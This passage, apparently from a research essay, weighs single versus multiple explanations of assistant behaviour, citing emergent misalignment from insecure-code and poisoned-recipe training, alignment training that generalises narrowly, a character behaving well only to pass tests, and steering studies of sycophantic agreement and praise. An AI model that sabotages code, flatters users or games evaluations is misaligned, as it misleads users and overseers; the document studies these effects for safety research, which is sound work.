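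The same argument may explain why misalignment spreads from insecure code to other behaviour. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would fit the insecure-code data just as well as a general villain. But stories contain many general villains, so a small change to the network may be enough to select one, whereas the narrower character needs an exception.

We can put this in terms of description length, although training does not literally count bits. Suppose the exception takes 10 bits to describe. If all the training examples are about code, it improves no predictions and only makes the description longer. If we add 100 harmless conversations, and the general villain is half as likely as the kind character to give each reply, the exception saves 100 bits on the replies, a net saving of 90. This fits the experiments with poisoned fish recipes, where adding safe recipes confined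 the misalignment to questions about fish and the sea.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule without changing the data. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data as well but behaved better on other questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to the task. Both support the idea that training tends to produce the broad solution. They do not show that this solution has to be a character, since any general tendency to give harmful answers would also be simpler than one with exceptions.

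The evidence on reuse in general is mixed. Features found in a pre-trained network usually work in its post-trained version too, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Another study found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text. But small pre-trained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Networks with no pre-training have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to reuse.

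How well the theory holds may depend on how much post-training developers do and how unusual the tasks are. Marks and colleagues had not found it less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become so. For example, a model trained for a long time to run factories from sensor readings would have few human characters to imitate.

### Good behaviour that stays narrow

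If an assistant's behaviour comes from one character, teaching it good behaviour in one setting should improve it in others. Two accounts from Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this happens only sometimes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores, not the results of separate audits.

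The success of the stories fits the persona selection model, since Marks and colleagues had recommended adding such stories to the training data three months earlier. The failure of direct training is harder to explain, because by the prediction rule, training on good responses to difficult cases should have made the Assistant more like a good character everywhere.

A supporter could answer that the rule depends on what a response reveals about the character. Many characters would behave well on a familiar kind of test, including one who only wanted to pass it, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of which character the Assistant is. Advice that includes reasons may be stronger evidence. We could test this answer, because it predicts that if readers can't tell whether a set of training responses came from a good character or one who wants to pass, the behaviour learned from those responses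 should not spread to other settings.

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model post, wrote in a December update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects.

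The difference may come partly from where the training starts. In the example with three characters, one bad response raised the probability of malice from 1% to 22%. If the competent character is already at 95%, one good response can raise it by at most five percentage points. Good training should spread more easily in a model that starts out bad. This happened in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where training on correct health advice reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.5%.

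A single persona doesn't account for an assistant that learns to behave well in one context but still misbehaves in another. If the persona is already good, there should be little misbehaviour to correct, and if not, training it to behave well in one context should improve its behaviour in others too. The natural conclusion is that post-training produces several versions of the Assistant, each tied to certain contexts, and that training one may leave the others largely unchanged. OpenAI's goblins did spread beyond the personality they came from, but nobody could have assumed this in advance. Developers who see a good result in one setting therefore still have reason to test the others.

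## Deciding whether several behaviours need one explanation or several

If a single persona does not account for everything an assistant does, we need a way to decide when a second explanation is worth adding. It helps to ask this separately about rules, which predict the output, and mechanisms, which cause it, because we may need more of one than the other.

### Tests for adding a rule or a mechanism

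Suppose we use one rule to predict whether an assistant endorses a false claim, whether it praises the user, and whether it gives up a correct answer when challenged. We test the rule on equally many cases of each target, and it makes 100 errors in total. If the errors had nothing to do with the target, we would expect about 33 for each, and rarely more than 43 for any one target. If 60 of the errors concern praise, the errors depend on the target, and praise probably needs its own rule. It may not need its own mechanism, because the program that labels replies as praise might make more mistakes than the programs that label the other two behaviours.

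Interventions give better evidence about mechanisms. If we can change one behaviour without changing another, the two do not depend on exactly the same things in the same way. But they may still share a mechanism and differ only in how easily they break. For example, slight damage to a network might ruin its long division but not its spelling, because division is harder. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes A but not B and another changes B but not A. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls this the gold standard for showing that two mental processes are distinct, and applies it to language models. Even with a double dissociation, two behaviours may share their early steps and differ only in the later ones.

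We can also ask whether an extra rule improves predictions of new replies enough to justify making the explanation longer. This test involves counting rules and doesn't require access to the network, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

### One shared rule or three separate ones

Description length, which adds the bits for a rule to the bits for correcting its errors, extends easily to several targets. Suppose one 20-bit rule covers all three targets and errs on 10% of cases for each. Three separate rules of 20 bits each err on only 8%. Correcting the errors takes 0.469 bits per case at an error rate of 10% and 0.402 bits at 8%. With 100 cases per target, or 300 in all, the totals are

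20 + 300 × 0.469 ≈ 161 bits for the shared rule, and

60 + 300 × 0.402 ≈ 181 bits for the separate rules.

| Explanation | Errors | Total, 100 cases per target | Total, 1,000 cases per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | 10% | 161 bits | 1,427 bits |
| Three separate rules | 8% | 181 bits | 1,267 bits |

The shared rule is better with 100 cases per target, and the separate rules are better with 1,000. Their totals are equal at about 200 cases per target, where the separate rules save as many bits by making fewer errors as the 40 extra bits they need. The right number of rules depends on the evidence as well as on the model, so two researchers with different amounts of data can correctly prefer different numbers of rules for the same model. Anyone who reports that a single rule is enough should say how many cases they tested.

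We can also use two rules for the three targets. Suppose the shared rule errs on 8% of cases for two of the targets and on 14% for praise, which is still 10% on average. With 1,000 cases per target, using the shared rule for all three now takes about 1,409 bits. If we keep it for the first two and add a separate rule for praise that errs on 8%, the total is 1,247 bits, which is 20 fewer than with three separate rules. We can tell which target to split off by comparing the shared rule's error rates across targets.

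We can't infer the number of mechanisms from any of these totals. For example, a single reward for approval might produce praise when users share their poems and agreement when they state facts, and we would then need two rules to predict the model's behaviour.

### Several behaviours called sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic agreement from praise in experiments that are a good example of a double dissociation. They also tested genuine agreement, in which the user is right. A model that agrees with a user who says 18 − 12 is 6 is agreeing genuinely, whereas agreeing that it is 5 would be sycophantic. The researchers only used questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

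For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. They could add the resulting direction to the activity to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0. For praise, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

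Genuine and sycophantic agreement can look identical in the text, since the model repeats the user's answer in both. In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions representing them were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The network seems to represent agreement in general first and separate the two kinds later, so neither one mechanism nor two describes it well. Developers who suppress agreement in general could also stop a model from agreeing with users who are right.

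The separation partly held on harder questions about common misconceptions. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The evidence on praise comes mainly from replies that the researchers had added compliments to.

Earlier researchers successfully steered sycophancy as if it were a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each kind of sycophancy. Steering that changes several behaviours at once is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

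Baez and colleagues asked whether agreement itself divides into separate behaviours. In their conversations, the user either makes a false claim, which the assistant corrects, or states a strong opinion, on which the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back. They trained a simple classifier on one kind of conversation to tell from the network's activity whether the assistant then gave in, and tested it on both kinds. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random reply that gave in above a random one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

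| Model | Facts to facts | Opinions to opinions | Facts to opinions | Opinions to facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions may need one explanation in Gemma and two partly overlapping ones in Llama. A classifier trained on one kind of conversation works almost as well on the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, and steering with the fact direction changed it by 19. The second effect is much smaller, but still too large for the two to be independent.

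Baez and colleagues also tested whether the split was useful. With one combined direction, they could reduce the rate of giving in to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions in Llama without spoiling too many replies. With two directions, they reached 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust, which gives more settings to choose from. The two-point gain on facts is especially uncertain, because a person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with only 88 of them.

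### Arithmetic without one procedure

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single procedure like the one people learn for adding any two numbers. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, with no written working. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made those answers more probable. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, which becomes the most probable answer because it fits more of the patterns than other numbers do.

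About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern they had defined. To check that the patterns mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because each answer depends on several patterns.

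We can treat each neuron as a separate mechanism, or describe them all as one mechanism in which many small contributions add up. The second description is shorter, but to predict which sums the model gets wrong, we need to know the individual contributions. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers occurred because the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, not because such neurons were missing.

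Later work found that different ways of asking a question share many of these neurons, although accuracy scores alone might have suggested a separate mechanism for each. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 8B the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. On multiplication, the model was right 75% of the time with symbols, 97% with code and 65% with word problems. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from a successful run in one format to a failed run in another corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

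Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment supports a shared last stage, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier stages. The model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activity may only have carried that answer to the output. The failures could still begin in parts of the network that differ between formats, such as those that extract the numbers from a word problem. The shared neurons' roles also varied somewhat. On average, only 31% matched exactly the same families of patterns in all three formats, although the overlap between families was well above chance.

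The form of the mechanism can also depend on how a model reads numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the models learned circular representations of numbers, which suit sums that wrap around at 1,000. When it took one token, several strategies worked, and which representation appeared depended randomly on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their findings might not hold for models that read numbers digit by digit. Their result is now best read as a description of how models from 2021 to 2024 did arithmetic when answering in one step. Current assistants can write out their working or run a program, so explaining their arithmetic would also require explaining those steps.

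### Good orbits and no law of force

A model can also predict one target almost perfectly without learning the law we would use to explain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even for solar systems it had not seen. Newton's law of gravitation accounts for all these orbits, so the researchers tested whether the network would apply it to a new task. They trained the network further to predict the size of the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions.

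In the correct formula, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law in every sample.

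Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law for the new task, but it is not good evidence that the network contains five mechanisms. A formula search applied to poor predictions may find a different formula each time, even if all the errors have one source.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a later study by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), suggests what that source might have been. It found that the original network had learned only a rough map of space because it treated nearby positions as unrelated tokens. The researchers then trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks robust. When a network could use the last 100 positions, its internal activity recorded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less exactly.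 When it could use only the last two positions, the reverse was true.

The networks with long inputs apparently predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, rather than by calculating forces, although the evidence comes only from reading their activity, not from intervening on it. If so, one rule can cover all the orbits without being the rule the researchers were looking for. The ellipse gave better predictions of distant positions because it is less sensitive to noise. Newton's law covers more targets, including forces, but these networks only had to predict positions. Likewise, if a model's sycophancy doesn't fit the single explanation we had in mind, we should try other single explanations before concluding that it needs several.

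Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. This makes sense if the networks kept mainly the information useful for predicting moves, since two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for a player who only has to move legally.

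### A few factors behind many test scores

Studies of test scores seem to favour having only a few explanations. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, looks for a small number of hidden quantities that account for the correlations between many tests. With a single factor and standardised scores, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between tests i and j should be

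λᵢ × λⱼ,

where λᵢ and λⱼ are their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should have a correlation of 0.72.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to 156 language models and ten common benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including one they named "long-document comprehension".

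The two results are compatible, because the number of factors depends on the tasks, the models and the rule for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues say they do not claim that eight is the one correct number. The factors' names are also uncertain, because rotating a set of factors, like turning the axes of a map, changes what each factor means without changing how well the set fits the correlations. The researchers chose a rotation that makes the factors easy to interpret.

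Factors are still useful for prediction. If several benchmarks have nearly the same loadings, a company choosing a model can run one of them and skip the rest. The factors also group tasks in ways that the tasks' formats would not suggest. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but they fell under different factors, presumably because GPQA requires difficult reasoning and TriviaQA mostly requires finding evidence.

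Tasks grouped under one factor need not have a single common cause inside a model. Suppose that ability consists of 100 pieces of knowledge, each of which varies independently from model to model, and that every task uses a random 60 of them. Any two tasks then share 36 pieces on average, so their scores have a correlation of about 36/60 = 0.6. A single factor with a loading of 0.77 on every task would fit these scores well, even though there are 100 separate causes and no general ability.

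A factor may also reflect something outside the abilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so scores in chess and French would rise together even if the two abilities used different parts of the network. When Kearns let size influence the abilities directly in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. The new statistical model fitted better by measures that penalise complexity and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Size is a cause of a kind, but it does not explain how any language model produces an answer.

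Factor analysis also covers only differences between models. If every model has the same mechanism to the same degree, no factor will represent it, because its effects do not vary. Conversely, models that praise users more might also agree with them more, and a factor analysis would then find one "sycophancy" factor, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues could change praise and agreement separately inside each model they steered. To test for a common cause, we would have to intervene on one model, for example by training it on one task and checking whether it improves on the others.

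### Many components, but few at a time

Although language models are very complicated, simple explanations of single behaviours are more plausible if a model has many mechanisms but uses only a few of them on any one input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) tested this idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by dividing up the weights of a small language model.

A network's weights form grids of numbers called matrices. The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. It trains the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for any one input. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed. The method then removes the unneeded pieces wholly or partly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the output. It also searches for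 the combinations that change the output most. Without this search, a piece could look unnecessary only because another piece cancelled its effect.

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. The method found 9,972 pieces in use, but on average only 205 of them (2.1%) mattered at any one position in a text. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that the number in use reflects something about the network, whereas some earlier methods find more features whenever they are allowed more.

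The full description is not clearly shorter than the network. Each piece takes roughly 1,500 to 3,800 numbers to describe, so all 9,972 take 15 to 38 million, compared with 28 million weights outside the vocabulary tables. But the 205 pieces that matter at one position take fewer than 0.8 million. An explanation of one prediction can therefore be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model, and both can be correct.

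Two behaviours can share some of their pieces, so counting the shared pieces is a more useful way to ask whether they need one explanation or several. Suppose each behaviour uses 200 pieces and they have 150 in common. We would expect only about four in common by chance, so the two behaviours would have largely the same causes. Intervening on the 50 pieces that only one behaviour uses could still change that behaviour without changing the other.

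Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". To check that the pieces are real, the researchers changed this one's output so that the model completed every emoticon as a shocked face with the mouth "o". The edit had about as few side effects as retraining the model for the same purpose, although retraining worked somewhat better.

Explaining even a single prediction can take more pieces than a person can easily follow. For the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Braun and colleagues reduced the explanation of this prediction to 150 pieces. One path through them carries the information that a princess is female, and another responds to the verb "lost" and makes words such as "her" more probable. When the researchers skipped the search for damaging combinations, they got much smaller explanations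 that looked easier to understand but left out pieces that mattered. These smaller explanations often predicted the right word more reliably than the model did, which makes them poor accounts of how the model works.

The method leaves several difficulties unresolved. With only the needed pieces kept, the model predicted about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training, so the explanation misses a good deal. The pieces also failed under a longer search for damaging combinations, though the researchers do not think complete robustness would be desirable. Another neural network selects which pieces matter, and that network also needs an explanation. Merely listing which 205 of the 9,972 pieces matter takes about 1,440 bits at each position.

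We also do not know how the numbers would change in a large assistant. The model in this study only continues text, so it has no refusals or apologies to explain, and each prediction concerns one token. A trait such as sycophancy shows up over whole replies and may involve different pieces at every position, and nobody has yet shown that a short list of pieces accounts for it.

### Reporting several rules

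When one rule is not enough, a report should give each rule with its scope, its accuracy and its known exceptions. For the insurance company's assistant, it might look like this:

| Target | Rule | Accuracy on new claims | Accuracy of a trivial rule | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepts claims under £500 and rejects the others | 84% | 61% ("always accepts") | Accepts half of larger claims that have a receipt |
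| Apology | Apologises if it has rejected the claim | 92% | 60% ("never apologises") | Also apologises to claimants who mention an injury |
| Length, to within 20 tokens | 120 tokens for an acceptance, 200 for a rejection | 81% | 45% ("always 120 tokens") | Longer replies when a claim lists several items |

The scope here might be claims for household goods, written in English, with the March version of the assistant and its usual system prompt. If the company changes the system prompt, it should test all three rules again, because one may fail while the others still hold. The report should also give the number of claims tested and rules tried.

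Two of the rules use the assistant's actual decision, which nobody knows before it replies. If we have only the claim, we must first predict the decision and then the apology. The prediction of an apology is right if both steps are right or if two errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability

0.84 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.08 ≈ 0.79,

so the accuracy falls from 92% to 79%. The table should therefore say which information each rule needs.

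We also can't work out from the separate figures how often all three rules are right about the same reply. It could be anywhere from 57% to 81%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Anyone who needs all three predictions to be right at once has to measure this directly.

The report should state evidence about mechanisms separately. For instance, it could say that removing one instruction from the system prompt stopped the apologies but didn't change the decisions. If nobody has tried such an intervention, the report should say that the rules may or may not have a common cause.
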